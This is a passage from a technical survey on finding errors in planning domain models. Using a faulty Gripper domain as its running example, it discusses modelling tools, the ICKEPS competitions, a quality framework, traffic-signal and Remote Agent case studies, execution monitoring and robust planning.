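In PDDL, the author can forget a precondition, as in fault A (`pick` doesn't require a free gripper), or an effect, as in fault B (`drop` doesn't free the gripper). In this notation, each change needs a state before the arrow and a state after it, so the author can't leave out either one.

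The author can still forget a whole line. If `drop` lacks the line for the gripper, the gripper stays busy forever, which is fault B again. If `pick` lacks it, the gripper never becomes busy, and `drop` is unusable. If both actions lack it, one gripper can carry any number of balls and every task still has a plan.

A diagram of the object's life cycle, with a node for each state and an arrow for each action, makes all three mistakes easy to see. The first has an arrow into "busy" but none out, the second has an arrow out but none in, and the third has two gripper states with no arrows. The program TIM derives a similar two-state machine from finished PDDL, whereas GIPO's users see it while they are still deciding what the actions do. The diagram won't show fault C, the locked door, unless the author thinks of the door as an object that changes.

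GIPO also has a stepper, in which the user picks action schemas and applies them one at a time. Unlike reading a planner's output, this lets the user try actions that would be pointless in a plan. With fault A, for example, someone who tries to pick up ball2 while the gripper holds ball1 will find that the model allows it. But the user has to think of trying this, and a modeller who forgot that grippers can be full may not.

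Other parts of GIPO check a model's syntax and some of its semantics, test whether the model supports known plans, and animate plans from external planners. GIPO can import and export typed PDDL models, with or without conditional effects.

### itSIMPLE: one drawing, several translations

Users of itSIMPLE draw the model in UML, the standard diagrams software engineers use to describe programs. A class diagram shows the types of objects and how they can be related, and an object diagram shows particular objects at one moment. The tool then translates the diagrams into PDDL for planners and into Petri nets for analysis.

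*itSIMPLE4.0* (2012) describes two kinds of analysis. In static analysis, the modeller draws snapshots of possible situations, such as the initial state, the goal or a desirable intermediate state, and compares them with the class diagram and its constraints. If the class diagram allows a gripper at most one ball, a snapshot with two balls in one gripper violates that constraint. But the two-ball task begins and ends with an empty gripper, so snapshots of its initial state and goal would not reveal fault A, and somebody has to check what the actions do in between.

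The dynamic analysis simulates the Petri net. A Petri net consists of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. For one gripper, the net could have a place "free", which starts with one token, and a place "holding":

| Model | `pick` | `drop` | Tokens after one pick and one drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | takes one from "free", adds one to "holding" | takes one from "holding", adds one to "free" | one |
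| Fault A | adds one to "holding" without needing one from "free" | as above | may be more than one |
| Fault B | as in the correct model | takes one from "holding" and adds none | none |

A modeller who knows there is one gripper should always see one token. The tokens show the same information as the mutex groups that Fast Downward computes, in a form people can watch.

The result depends on the translator, as it did with the model checkers that needed a translation from PDDL. If somebody corrects the exported PDDL by hand and doesn't update the drawings, the modeller can also end up analysing a different model from the one the planner uses. The tool works with at least 14 planners, including FF, LPG and POPF, and people may well be tempted to adjust the PDDL to suit one of them.

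The benefits claimed for both tools are plausible, but evidence that people make fewer mistakes with them is harder to find. Researchers have modelled the same new domains with a text editor, a UML-based tool and an object-based notation, and drew lessons about the strengths and weaknesses of each. These lessons can help someone choose an approach, but they also depend on how well the modellers knew each one. Strobel and Kirsch's user test did count errors found, but it used a text editor for PDDL rather than a graphical tool.

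### Five rounds of ICKEPS

The competition is part of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS). ICAPS (2005) justified the first round by pointing out that a flawed domain model leads to a flawed application. Seven systems took part in Monterey on 7 June 2005, and their functions differed so much that the judges split them into two categories. In the results ICAPS published, GIPO won among the general tools, ahead of itSIMPLE and the German workbench ModPlan.

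ARMS, from Hong Kong, won the category for specific tools. It learns action schemas from example plans, as an alternative to writing them by hand. It competed against Hamlet, which acquires knowledge that guides a planner's search, Tailor, which helps end users modify procedures by giving instructions, and PlanWorks, which ICAPS lists as a debugging environment for constraint-based planning systems. Of the seven tools, PlanWorks had the description closest to finding mistakes, but a modeller can't learn much about either PlanWorks or ARMS from the result.

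The second round followed in Providence in 2007. The third, in Thessaloniki in 2009, was for translators, which are tools that turn a description in the language of an application area into input for a planner. Such a tool could prevent many errors in the PDDL, because people who know the application would not have to write PDDL themselves. Correctness would then depend on the original description and the translator.

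ICAPS's *ICKEPS* (2012) announced that the fourth round of the competition would focus on the knowledge-engineering process "as a whole". In the fifth round, in 2016, teams modelled set scenarios at the conference. Chrpa, McCluskey and colleagues (2017) review that round in *The Fifth International Competition on Knowledge Engineering for Planning and Scheduling* and see the series as meant to promote the importance of knowledge-engineering methods and tools.

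ICAPS's *ICKEPS 2016* (2016) called the competition biennial, although the last two gaps between rounds had been three and four years. A sixth round does not seem to have followed. The KEPS workshop has continued, and in 2026 it still described the competition in the present tense, as an event about software tools and techniques for encoding domains.

Because the task changed from round to round, the results can't show whether tools improved between 2005 and 2016.

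### What the scores could measure

The 2016 format was the most informative for comparing models because all teams worked from the same scenarios. The scoring criteria combined judges' assessments of qualities such as correctness and readability with counts such as the number of predicates and their arity (how many arguments each takes).

The counts can help show when a planner may need more time and memory. With 100 balls, 20 rooms and two grippers, the predicate `(carry ?b ?g)` has 200 ground facts. Adding the room as a third argument raises this to 4,000. But the counts help very little in finding errors. Gripper has four predicates with six arguments in total, and faults A and B change neither number. Correcting fault C requires a new predicate for locked doors, so a score that rewards small numbers would favour the uncorrected model.

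The remaining measure is the judges' opinion of correctness. Experts reading a short model may well notice a missing precondition, but they face the same difficulties as any other reader, and they can only compare the model with the scenario they were given. A written scenario also spares the teams one of the hardest parts of the work, which is finding out what the model needs to cover. In an application, somebody has to discover that the door is sometimes locked. Finally, a team may score well because of its own skill more than the quality of its tool.

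None of the competition rounds appears to have measured how many seeded errors a tool or its users find, or how reliable the models were in use. The wins by GIPO and ARMS are therefore evidence that expert judges liked these systems, but only weakly suggest that the systems lead to correct models.

A stricter test could follow the example of another competition at the same conference in 2016, which gave planners a mix of solvable and unsolvable tasks and awarded points only for correctly identifying the unsolvable ones. A modelling competition could likewise mix correct and damaged models and ask entrants which are which. Without the correct models, a tool that flagged every model would get full marks. Much of the material already exists, including Sleath and Bercher's 56 flawed models and the damaged domains that Lin and colleagues used in their repair experiments.

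This would suit checkers and repair programs better than GIPO or itSIMPLE, which are supposed to prevent errors while people write models. For GIPO and itSIMPLE, the organisers could keep the 2016 format and run hidden positive and negative test plans on the finished models. They would have to prescribe action names and parameters, or a plan for one team's model would not run in another's. The teams could still choose their own predicates, as long as each also wrote the problem files.

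In *The International Competition on Knowledge Engineering for Planning and Scheduling*, Vallati and Chrpa review the formats of past rounds and suggest alternatives. They consider the competition series pivotal for developing tools and for the long-term use of planning in practice.

### A framework for model quality

Judging a model also requires agreeing on what makes one good. McCluskey and colleagues define five qualities of a proven model, such as accuracy and completeness, which describe how the model relates to its requirements. In *A Quality Framework for Automated Planning Knowledge Models* (2021), Vallati and McCluskey argue that this notion of semantic quality is too general to measure directly. They adapt SEQUAL, a 1994 framework for conceptual models of any kind, and split quality into aspects that people can, in principle, assess separately.

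Most conceptual models help people understand or communicate something. A planning model mainly has to let a planner generate plans with certain characteristics, so Vallati and McCluskey include the planner and the plans in the framework. It has seven components: the requirements, somebody's interpretation of them, the knowledge available to that person, the language, the model, the planning engine and the plans. Six processes connect or change these components. Each of them gives errors a different way in, as these Gripper examples illustrate:

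| Process | What happens | How an error could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Articulation | someone interprets the requirements and writes the model | the author never learns about the locked door, or knows that a drop frees the gripper but forgets to write it |
| Reflection | the choice of language affects the model and the engine | the language has no durations, so the author leaves them out |
| Execution | the engine generates plans from the model | the planner ignores part of the language |
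| Activation | experience with the plans changes the requirements | users see a strange plan and add a rule that is too strict |
| Changes | the requirements change for other reasons | the robot gets a basket, but the model still allows one ball at a time |
| Evolution | someone rewrites the model for speed or readability | a precondition gets lost in the new version |

The first row separates two errors that look the same in the file. If the author knew about the door but forgot to write it down, rereading the model may be enough to catch the omission. If the author's interpretation lacked the door, proofreading won't help, and the author has to go back to the people who know the building. Parsers, invariants and repair programs all need a written model, so they can be used only after the author has interpreted the domain, correctly or not.

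The last row concerns models that have already passed their tests. According to Vallati and McCluskey, modellers usually reformulate a model for performance once they have thoroughly tested and validated it, and automatic reformulation tends to make it harder for human experts to read. The planner then runs a different version from the one the experts approved. The obvious precaution is to rerun all the test plans on the new version. D-VAL, which can prove that two models solve the same problems, would be a stronger check where its assumptions about the actions hold.

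Physical quality, one of the quality aspects, concerns whether the model exists as an explicit, lasting artefact that people can interpret and an engine can use. A model that only its author understands would do badly on this aspect, and nobody else could maintain it when the requirements change.

Vallati and McCluskey used the framework to assess a range of modelling tools and found areas and processes that the tools do not support appropriately. They make no assumption about whether a person, a program or both interpret the requirements, so the framework also covers a model drafted by a language model. In *Knowledge Engineering for Planning and Scheduling in the LLM Era* (2025), Vallati, Barták and colleagues examine how language models could help with developing a planning model.

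### Traffic control: a model in daily use

Some of the same researchers have put a planning model to practical use in a system that times traffic lights, developed by the company Simplifai Systems and the University of Huddersfield. The University of Huddersfield's *AI traffic management system expands into China with granting of new patent* (2026) reports trials in Hull and Kirklees and commercial use in Blackpool and Glasgow, with Sheffield to follow. McCluskey, Lindsay, Vallati and McCabe described the work in 2026 in *The Role of Knowledge Engineering within a Fielded Planning Application* at KEPS and in an experience report at UK PlanSIG. McCabe founded Simplifai and McCluskey leads its research, so they know the system well but also have an interest in its success.

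Unlike Gripper, the traffic domain involves processes that continue over time, such as cars flowing through a junction, so the planner uses PDDL+, an extension of PDDL that can represent them. Many possible errors are therefore wrong numbers. Suppose one car gets through every two seconds of green in the model, but only one every two and a half seconds at the real junction. The planner gives a queue of 20 cars 40 seconds of green, and four cars are still waiting when the light changes. A plan validator would report no error, because every action in the plan was possible and the lights worked as they should.

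The initial state is another source of errors. For a major road corridor in Kirklees, the developers had to combine fixed information, such as the layout of the roads, with values that the system acquires while it runs. A program assembles a new problem from live data each time, so the checks have to be automatic too, whereas a person can read through a hand-written problem.

A third difficulty is the equipment that carries out the plans. El Kouaiti, Percassi and colleagues, in *Deployable Yet Effective Traffic Signal Optimisation via Automated Planning* (2024), adapted earlier planning methods to the legacy control systems common in British towns. Traffic engineers set constraints that the plans had to respect. A model that describes the traffic perfectly can still make a too-permissive error by producing a plan that the installed controller can't follow. These constraints can differ even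 between installations in the same area, so a model that works at one installation needs new checks at the next.

El Kouaiti and colleagues checked the results by validating the plans and simulating them on historical data. Bhatnagar, Guo and colleagues describe a more direct check of the model in *Automated Planning for Generating and Simulating Traffic Signal Strategies*. Developers can simulate traffic with the planning model and compare the simulation with the output of SCOOT2Plan, a tool that works with data from the traffic-control system SCOOT. The comparison serves as a numerical positive test plan. If the model replays the signal timings of a past day and predicts queues that never formed, the model contains an error. Historical data are less conclusive about new timings, because drivers never experienced them.

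People can also inspect the plans. *Traffic Signal Plans Explorer* (Doria, Percassi and colleagues, 2026) presents a web-based tool that lets traffic experts and non-specialists look at the settings of each junction and simulate a plan step by step. It can also pass the plan to SUMO, a separate traffic simulator. This is useful because SUMO's rules for traffic flow don't come from the planning model, although both could still rely on the same faulty measurements.

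The trial in Hull tested the system on a real road. According to Highways News' *Hull City Council harnesses innovative AI technology to tackle congestion*, data from five days in late 2023 led to an estimate that the system could shorten average peak journeys by 19%. When the system controlled the lights on part of Anlaby Road for a week in February 2024, morning peak journeys were about 16.9% shorter than in a typical November week. This was close to the estimate, which is encouraging for the model. But one week on one road can't separate the effect of the new timings from ordinary differences between November and February, and a shorter average journey could hide errors that matter only in rare situations, such as a road closure.

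## Which errors pass every check

Some errors can pass every check in the earlier sections. The table shows which of six checks find each of eight kinds of error. "Finds" means a modeller who works systematically through the model's own actions and predicates will come across the error. "May find" means the result depends on the particular error or on luck. The entries assume a model like Gripper, whose preconditions and goals never require a fact to be false. For negative test plans, the entries count only the last step, the one that must fail.

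| Error | Text | Reachable states | No plan found | Positive test plans | Negative test plans | Language-model review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notation slip | may find | may find | may find | may find | may find | may find |
| Missing effect that makes a fact true (fault B) | may find | may find | may find | finds | cannot | may find |
| Extra precondition | may find | may find | may find | finds | cannot | may find |
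| Missing precondition (fault A) | may find | may find | cannot | cannot | finds | may find |
| Missing side effect (a fact should become false) | may find | may find | cannot | cannot | finds | may find |
| Wrong duration or quantity | cannot | may find | may find | may find | may find | may find |
| Missing predicate (fault C) | cannot | cannot | cannot | cannot | may find | may find |
| World has changed since the model was written | cannot | cannot | cannot | may find | may find | cannot |

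A parser reports a notation slip that makes the file illegal. A slip that leaves the file legal, such as the missing space that creates a room named `-room`, behaves like one of the other errors and is just as hard to find.

A parser can't detect a wrong number in a model, because the wrong number is as syntactically valid as the right one. If the duration for a move is too long, for example, the planner may reject a plan that would meet its deadline, and if it is too short, the planner may accept a plan that misses it.

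The last column never contains "finds" because no language model in the repair experiment by Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher corrected every seeded error. The entry for fault C, the locked door, is based on common sense because the experiment did not cover it. If a language model was trained on a lot of text about buildings, its output may well include a question about doors.

For the last row, suppose the robot's owner fits a larger gripper that can hold two balls. The model still satisfies its invariants and matches the recorded outcome of every test, so somebody has to repeat the plans on the real robot to notice that it can now pick up a second ball.

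### A finite test set fits many models

Gripper is a favourable case for testing. There are 40 ways to change a single line using the existing predicates and each action's own parameters (14 omissions and 26 additions). The seven-step plan and the six negative test plans described earlier catch 30 of them. Nine of the other ten never change the outcome of a plan that starts from a legal state. For example, `drop` could add the robot's position, which it already requires. The tenth only forbids moving from a room to itself.

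Passing even these tests does not prove the model correct. Suppose balls heavier than two kilograms slip out of the gripper, and both test balls are light. A correct domain would then need a predicate `light` and a precondition in `pick` that requires it. That domain gives the same results as the ordinary model on all seven tests, and would do so on a thousand more with light balls. Any finite test set uses a limited number of objects and steps, so it leaves untested any rule that matters only for other objects or longer plans.

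*Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (2024) compares generated domains with the originals by checking whether they agree on a sample of plans. Any disagreement proves that two domains differ, but they can agree on the whole sample and still not be equivalent.

The planner in NASA's Remote Agent, which controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 in 1999, had billions of possible inputs. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the testers reduced them to 20 parameters, such as the start time and the state of the camera, and chose a few values for each. One set of tests used every chosen value at least once, and another covered every pair of values. Running and analysing 289 cases took six work-weeks.

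Testing missed one error because it depended on three values at once: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation images, and the length of the turn towards the first asteroid. The team found it by chance while integrating the software. Smith and colleagues note that an equation relating the three values would have shown which combinations to test, but somebody would have had to derive it from the model.

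### Beliefs that author and tester share

A faulty model can pass a test whose expected outcome is wrong. Suppose the modeler who introduced fault A believes that the gripper can hold two balls, and so leaves out the precondition `(free ?g)` and records the five-step plan as a positive test. The faulty model passes. If a colleague then corrects the model, the test fails and the correction looks like a mistake.

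The Remote Agent's testers similarly assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that real turns could take over an hour, which put the planner under time pressure that the tests had never created.

Smith and colleagues saw "little point in validating the model against itself", so they wrote a separate set of requirements in first-order logic. Spacecraft experts reviewed an English translation, and a program checked every plan against the logical version. The researchers warn that the requirements could still be incomplete and the translations wrong.

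The modeller's false beliefs are less likely to affect evidence that predates the model. In *Safe Agents in Space*, Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005) modelled the satellite EO-1 when it was already in operation. They had the planner generate commands for past science requests and compared these with the commands that had actually run. A difference in order could mean that the model lacked a constraint. They also compared the satellite's recorded telemetry with their software's predictions, and staff from several areas of operations reviewed the command comparisons. These checks can expose a false belief that only the modeller holds, but not one that the operators share, nor a missing constraint that no past request came close to violating.

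### Two buildings with the same description

No check that uses only the existing predicates can express fault C, however much computing time it has. Gripper has no predicate for doors, so it represents the building with the door open (*w*₁) and with the door locked (*w*₂) as the same state *s*.

Any precondition made from the existing predicates depends only on *s*, so it has the same value for both buildings. The model is therefore wrong about *w*₂ if it allows `move` in *s*, and wrong about *w*₁ if it forbids it. Invariants and safety properties made from these predicates can't distinguish the two buildings either.

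The missing information has to come from outside the model. Contradictory test results show that a predicate is missing, but not which one. Bercher and colleagues mention a 2024 method in which a language model works out why a plan failed and can add new predicates. The method repairs only preconditions, but that is the kind of repair `move` needs. Somebody still has to observe a failure first. Adding the door also does not prove that the vocabulary is complete, because nobody can list everything that might prevent an action (the qualification problem).

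### Comparing two models completely

A complete comparison with the true domain would reveal the errors that these checks miss. *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines* defines two relations useful for this comparison. Two tasks are plan equivalent if exactly the same action sequences solve both. Task P is plan dominant over task Q if every plan that solves Q also solves P. For any given Gripper task, the version with fault A is plan dominant over the correct version, which is plan dominant over the version with fault B.

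Deciding whether two tasks are plan equivalent is at least as hard as deciding whether a task has a plan, because a task has no plan exactly when it is equivalent to a copy whose goal no action sequence can reach. Bercher and colleagues point out that the plans of a classical task form a regular language, and that checking whether one regular language contains another is PSPACE-complete in general. For hierarchical models, some questions about two sets of plans are undecidable, such as whether they have infinitely many plans in common.

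These results concern one task at a time, but a domain model covers infinitely many. D-VAL, the tool by Shrinah and colleagues, can compare whole domain models if their actions meet its assumptions. It uses a logical constraint solver to look for a mapping between the two models' variables, so the names do not have to match. One example compares Mystery, a domain with disguised names, with its undisguised version.

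A modeller does not have the true domain to compare with, but a second model could substitute for it if another person independently writes one from the same requirements. A planner can then search for a plan that is valid in only one of the two models, as Lin and colleagues did to create their test plans, and an expert can decide whether the plan would work. If both modellers forget the door, the search will not reveal the omission.

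### Why the cheapest plan often exposes a missing constraint

Many planners minimise cost, such as the number of steps or the total time. This makes some errors much easier to find than others.

Let *C* be the cost of the cheapest plan in the true domain and *C*′ the cost of the cheapest plan in the model. In a model like Gripper, a too-permissive error leaves every working plan valid and may add others, so

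*C*′ ≤ *C*.

If *C*′ is less than *C*, every plan an optimal planner returns will fail in the world, because a plan that works costs at least *C*. With fault A, *C*′ is 5 and *C* is 7.

Obeying a real constraint often makes a plan longer. Carrying one ball at a time takes extra trips, and avoiding a locked door takes a detour. If the author forgets such a constraint, the optimal plan often violates it, so anyone who carries out the plan or reads it carefully can discover the error without looking for it. A plan that looks too short is a good candidate for a negative test.

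An optimal planner does not always reveal an error. Suppose `pick` no longer deletes the ball's old position, so the model counts a carried ball as still lying in room A. The robot must still bring both balls to room B, which takes seven steps as before, and all the seven-step plans work. *C*′ equals *C*, so an optimal planner never reveals the error in this task. In other models, working and failing plans can tie for the lowest cost, and whether the planner reveals the error then depends on how it breaks ties.

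The forbidden action may also not be part of an optimal plan. If a locked door lies on a long detour, the optimal plan does not go through it, whether or not the model has a predicate for locks. A planner that accepts any plan, not just an optimal one, may miss a shortcut that uses the forbidden action because of the order in which it searches. An extra precondition elsewhere can also block that shortcut, so that one error hides the other.

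Too-restrictive errors remove plans, so *C*′ ≥ *C*. The planner returns either no plan or one that works but may cost more than necessary, so minimising cost never exposes these errors by producing a plan that fails.

Bercher and colleagues describe a method by Sreedharan and Katz (2023) that starts with a permissive, or "optimistic", model, which accepts every plan of the true domain and possibly others. A planner generates several different plans, and a simulator tests them. When a plan fails, the method adds preconditions or removes effects, keeping the model consistent with all the earlier successes and failures. This works only if the simulator contains the constraints that the model lacks.

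### Errors in competition benchmarks

Planning competitions publish corrections to their benchmark models, which provide a small public record of experts' mistakes. The International Planning Competition (2014) listed seven corrections. In a solitaire domain, `suit` was the name of both a type and a predicate. Six tasks about mixing drinks had undeclared objects in their goals, and 18 tasks in two other domains had no solution. Two corrections added missing entries to the `:requirements` line. The last one removed an action called `move-in-city`, which required a predicate that the benchmark tasks did not define. No task needed this action, so planners could solve the benchmarks despite the error.

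Older corrections are similar. In March 2006, the organisers of IPC-5 (2006), the fifth competition, replaced `>` with `>=` in constraints that compared the stored amounts of two goods, because the strict version had made the problem unsolvable. They said debugging was difficult because they had no planner that supported the new constraints. In April, IPC-5's *Last Test Domain and Fixed Bug in Storage GroundedPreferences* (2006) reported that four tasks used undefined preferences in their measure of plan quality. The organisers' software had removed these preferences from the files because every plan satisfied them, and a member of a competing team noticed the error. Richter spotted that a block-stacking task gave the total cost no initial value, and Refanidis uploaded a correction the next day (Richter and Refanidis, *example domains*, 2008).

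None of these corrections restores a missing precondition like the one in fault A. This probably reflects how competitions work more than which errors modellers make. Nobody carries out the plans, and a plan counts as correct if a validator accepts it in the published model. The benchmark is its own true domain, so there is nothing to contradict an error that makes the model too permissive.

### Errors in the Remote Agent planner

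The Remote Agent's testers had separate requirements to compare the plans with, and they found many incorrect plans. Smith and colleagues sorted the bugs by type and by how the team found them:

| Type of bug | Tests of chosen values and pairs | Interface tests and incidental finds |
|---|---|---|
| No plan within the time limit | 32 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 42 | 9 |
| Interfaces | 28 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 27 | 30 |

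Fifty-one bugs led to incorrect plans, and 33 left the planner without a plan in time. The paper does not separate errors in the domain model from other causes, so these figures are not counts of too-permissive and too-restrictive errors. They still suggest that the competition lists are missing a large category. The systematic tests found 88% of the bugs in the first two rows, but nobody knows how many bugs escaped both kinds of testing. Smith and colleagues concede that they had no objective measure of the planner's reliability.

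The mission also changed after most of the testing. In March 1999, the Deep Space 1 project asked the team not to switch off the camera, because of temperature concerns, and to limit engine thrust to about 12 hours. The team replaced a six-day scenario with a two-day one, which removed most of the slack between activities. Nayak and colleagues report 22 change requests for the planner from this period, a little over 9% of all its problem reports. In most of these cases, the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan in time.

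The best-known failure of the experiment came from the executive, the software that carries out plans, and not from the planning model, so it does not belong in this record. On 18 May 1999, the Remote Agent failed to stop the ion engine as planned because the executive lacked a safeguard and two of its threads deadlocked, each waiting for the other. This deadlock had not occurred once in thousands of runs on the ground. Smith and colleagues report that the planner showed no faults in flight.

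### The case for leaving errors alone

Many surviving errors may never matter for the tasks that people run. The unused action in the 2014 benchmarks is one example, and *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines* constructs others. It adds a second version of `drop` to Gripper that frees the gripper but does not put the ball anywhere, so the ball disappears from the model. If the goal gives every ball a destination, no plan can contain this action, and the only damage is that planners may take longer. But a plan can use it to get rid of ball2 if the goal mentions only ball1.

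Correcting a harmless error also has drawbacks. Shrinah and Eder warn that engineers who pursue violations no planner would produce may overlook violations a planner could produce. As the flight experiment approached, the Remote Agent team rejected more and more proposed fixes to its software, including six of the last ten, because it no longer had time to retest everything. The team often left a bug in place and restricted the scenario so that it would not occur.

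A modeller can check whether a suspected error is harmless. If `pick` may lack a precondition, for example, the modeller can add it to a copy of the model and validate the plans from past tasks against that copy. If they are all valid, the missing precondition made no difference to those plans. For a future task, the modeller can run Shrinah and Eder's goal-constrained check. If a complete search finds no violation, the error is harmless for that goal, at least with a planner that avoids unnecessary steps.

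The Remote Agent team took a comparable approach to its two-day scenario, which it designed to avoid harmful interactions between the model's constraints, even if the spacecraft had to replan partway through. The team then identified 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. The tests revealed two more bugs, and the analysis showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at only about 0.5% of possible start times. The team prepared a procedure for that case.

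Nobody can run such a check for an error that nobody suspects. The remaining evidence is the record of past runs. If a fraction *p* of tasks fails because of the model, the chance of *n* independent successes in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This falls to about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*. After 300 tasks without such a failure, a rate above 1% is therefore unlikely, but only for tasks drawn from the same mix. A new scenario, a heavier ball or a different goal can make the old record irrelevant. A record of failed plans also doesn't reveal errors that make the model too restrictive. To find those, the operators would have to track tasks that the planner reported as unsolvable and plans that an expert could have shortened.

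## Acting on a model that may still be wrong

A model has no record of successful runs until someone lets the robot act on it. An execution monitor, a program that compares the model with the world while a plan runs, makes this less risky. Before each action, the monitor uses sensors to check whether the action's preconditions are true. After the action, it compares the observed state with the state the model predicts. If the two differ, the monitor can stop the robot, call the planner to make a new plan from the observed state, or repair the old plan.

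### What a monitor catches

Suppose the robot carries out the five-step Gripper plan that fault A allows, where `pick` lacks the precondition `(free ?g)`. The first pick goes as predicted. Before the second, the monitor checks the two preconditions that `pick` still has in the model, which are that ball2 and the robot are both in room A. Both hold, so the monitor allows the action. It detects the failure only afterwards, when ball2 is still on the floor although the model predicts that the hand holds it. By then, the failed pick may have knocked ball1 out of the gripper. The monitor would also detect fault C, the locked door, only after the robot has tried to drive through.

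The comparison after each action also exposes some errors that don't make the plan fail. With fault B, where `drop` lacks the effect `(free ?g)`, the one-ball plan works and passes as a positive test. But after the drop, the model predicts an occupied hand while the sensors report a free one. If `pick` didn't delete the ball's old position, the monitor would detect the error after the first pick, although an optimal planner never reveals it in the two-ball task. An extra precondition would stay hidden, because the planner never uses the action when that precondition is false.

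All of this requires sensors that measure each fact independently of the model. If a program computes `free` from the model's own effects, the "observation" will always match the prediction. Sensors can also be wrong, as in the UniDomain robot system, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the domain model is wrong.

Some mismatches don't require a new plan. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes anomalies that leave the rest of the plan executable from those that will block a later step. If someone moves a third ball that the task doesn't involve, the robot can carry on. A monitor can check whether the rest of the plan is still executable by simulating the remaining actions from the observed state, as a plan validator would.

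Zaidins and colleagues cite work from 2006 reporting that, when a later step will fail, repairing the plan can be faster than planning from scratch and changes less of the original plan. They compared three repair programs for hierarchical plans on three competition domains. REWRITE, which builds a new planning task whose solutions must begin with the actions already executed, was often the slowest. IPyHOPPER simulates the plan forward and did well on small problems. SHOPFixer records which action supplies which precondition, which helped on larger problems.

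These programs repair the plan and leave the model as it is. That works when something outside the plan interferes, such as a person moving a ball, but not when the model is wrong. After the failed second pick in Gripper, the robot still holds ball1 and ball2 is still in room A. In the faulty model, the shortest plan from this state begins with `pick ball2 room-a hand`, the action that just failed. A robot that only replans could retry it forever. The monitor therefore needs a limit on retries, and the modeller should save the failed run as a negative test plan for repairing the model.

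A monitor also can't detect anything that the model doesn't represent. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to room B, every fact in the Gripper model still matches the prediction, so the monitor reports a normal run.

### Planning with doubts written into the model

Sometimes modellers know which lines they are unsure about. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets them mark these lines as possible preconditions and effects, each weighted by how likely it is to be real. Its example is also a version of Gripper, in which the gripper may have an internal fault that stops it from lifting heavy balls, so `(light ?b)` becomes a possible precondition of the pick-up action.

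Each way of deciding which possible lines are real gives one complete model, called a completion. With *K* doubtful lines there are 2ᴷ completions. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completions *D* in which it reaches the goal:

R(π) = Σ Pr(*D*), summed over every *D* in which π succeeds.

Take a modeller who isn't sure about the two lines behind faults A and B. Suppose the modeller gives a probability of 0.9 that `pick` requires a free gripper and 0.8 that `drop` frees it, and treats the two as independent. The two-ball task then has four completions:

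| `pick` requires a free gripper | `drop` frees the gripper | Probability | Five-step plan | Seven-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.72 | fails | works |
| yes | no | 0.18 | fails | fails |
| no | yes | 0.08 | works | works |
| no | no | 0.02 | works | works |

The five-step plan has a robustness of 0.10 and the seven-step plan 0.82. A planner that maximises robustness picks the longer plan, even though the modeller never settled either question.

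A backup action can also make a plan more robust. In another example from Nguyen and colleagues, the first action achieves the goal unless it turns out to have a precondition that is false, and the second action may also achieve the goal. If every weight is one half, the plan works in six of eight completions, so its robustness is 0.75. Raising the weight of the doubtful precondition to 0.9 makes the plan fail with probability 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45, so its robustness falls to 0.55.

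This calculation assumes that a failed action leaves the state unchanged, so that the backup can still work. That is optimistic for a gripper that may drop what it holds. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that repeating an action would help if the outcome were random, but it doesn't help here. If the gripper can't lift heavy balls, it will fail on every one.

In *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) prove that computing a plan's robustness is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. They describe two ways to find robust plans. The first turns each doubtful line of the model into a fact that is fixed but unknown, then passes the task to a planner for uncertain initial states, but this worked only for small problems. The second, a search program called PISA, uses robustness to guide the search and handled much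 larger problems. In most of the domains they tested, PISA found better plans in less time than a state-of-the-art planner for incomplete models.

The weakness of the approach is that someone has to identify where the model might be wrong. An author who leaves out `(free ?g)` by mistake has no reason to mark it as possible. Marking everything wouldn't help, because the 40 possible single-line changes to Gripper would allow up to 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) completions, and few plans would work in most of them.

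A program can propose some of the candidates instead. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) describes a method that generates a weighted set of candidate models and then looks for the plan most likely to succeed across them. In its packing domain, the candidates include a predicate named only `pred_0`, and the method considers each combination of items for which this predicate might be true. Unlike marking lines that use existing predicates, this method can add a new predicate, which could represent a hidden property such as "fragile".

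### Letting the first attempt decide

Robust planning in this form fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. A robot that observes the results of its actions can do better, because its first attempt at an action may show how that action works. *Planning with Uncertain Action Models* (Percassi, Saetti and Scala, 2026) gives each uncertain action a list of alternative effects. The first execution reveals which one is real, and the action has the same effect every time after that. The planner must find a strategy that reaches the goal whichever effects are real.

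One of their examples is a robot that doesn't know whether a door is open. In Gripper, `move room-a room-b` could put the robot in room B or leave it in room A. If a corridor also connects the rooms, the robot can try the door and, if it is still in room A, use the corridor from then on. If there is no corridor, no strategy guarantees the goal, and a complete planner can report this before the robot moves.

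One might expect such planning to be much harder than ordinary planning, since three doors with two possible effects each already give eight possible models. Percassi and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete, the same as ordinary planning. When the planner first uses an uncertain action, it continues with one outcome and stores the others as tasks to solve later. It always takes up the most recently stored task first. If action *a* has *m*ₐ possible effects, it never has to store more than

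Σ (*m*ₐ − 1)

tasks at once, which is three for the three doors.

In practice, planning time still rises steeply as the number of possible models grows. Percassi and colleagues had to write new test domains because the existing benchmarks for uncertain effects could only be solved by repeating an action until it worked. In their version of block stacking, some blocks may be slippery, and a few slippery blocks slowed down even small tasks. They tested two translations, one into ordinary planning and one into planning with random effects. The second did better overall, but choosing the faster translation for each task would have solved about 6% more tasks than using the second alone.

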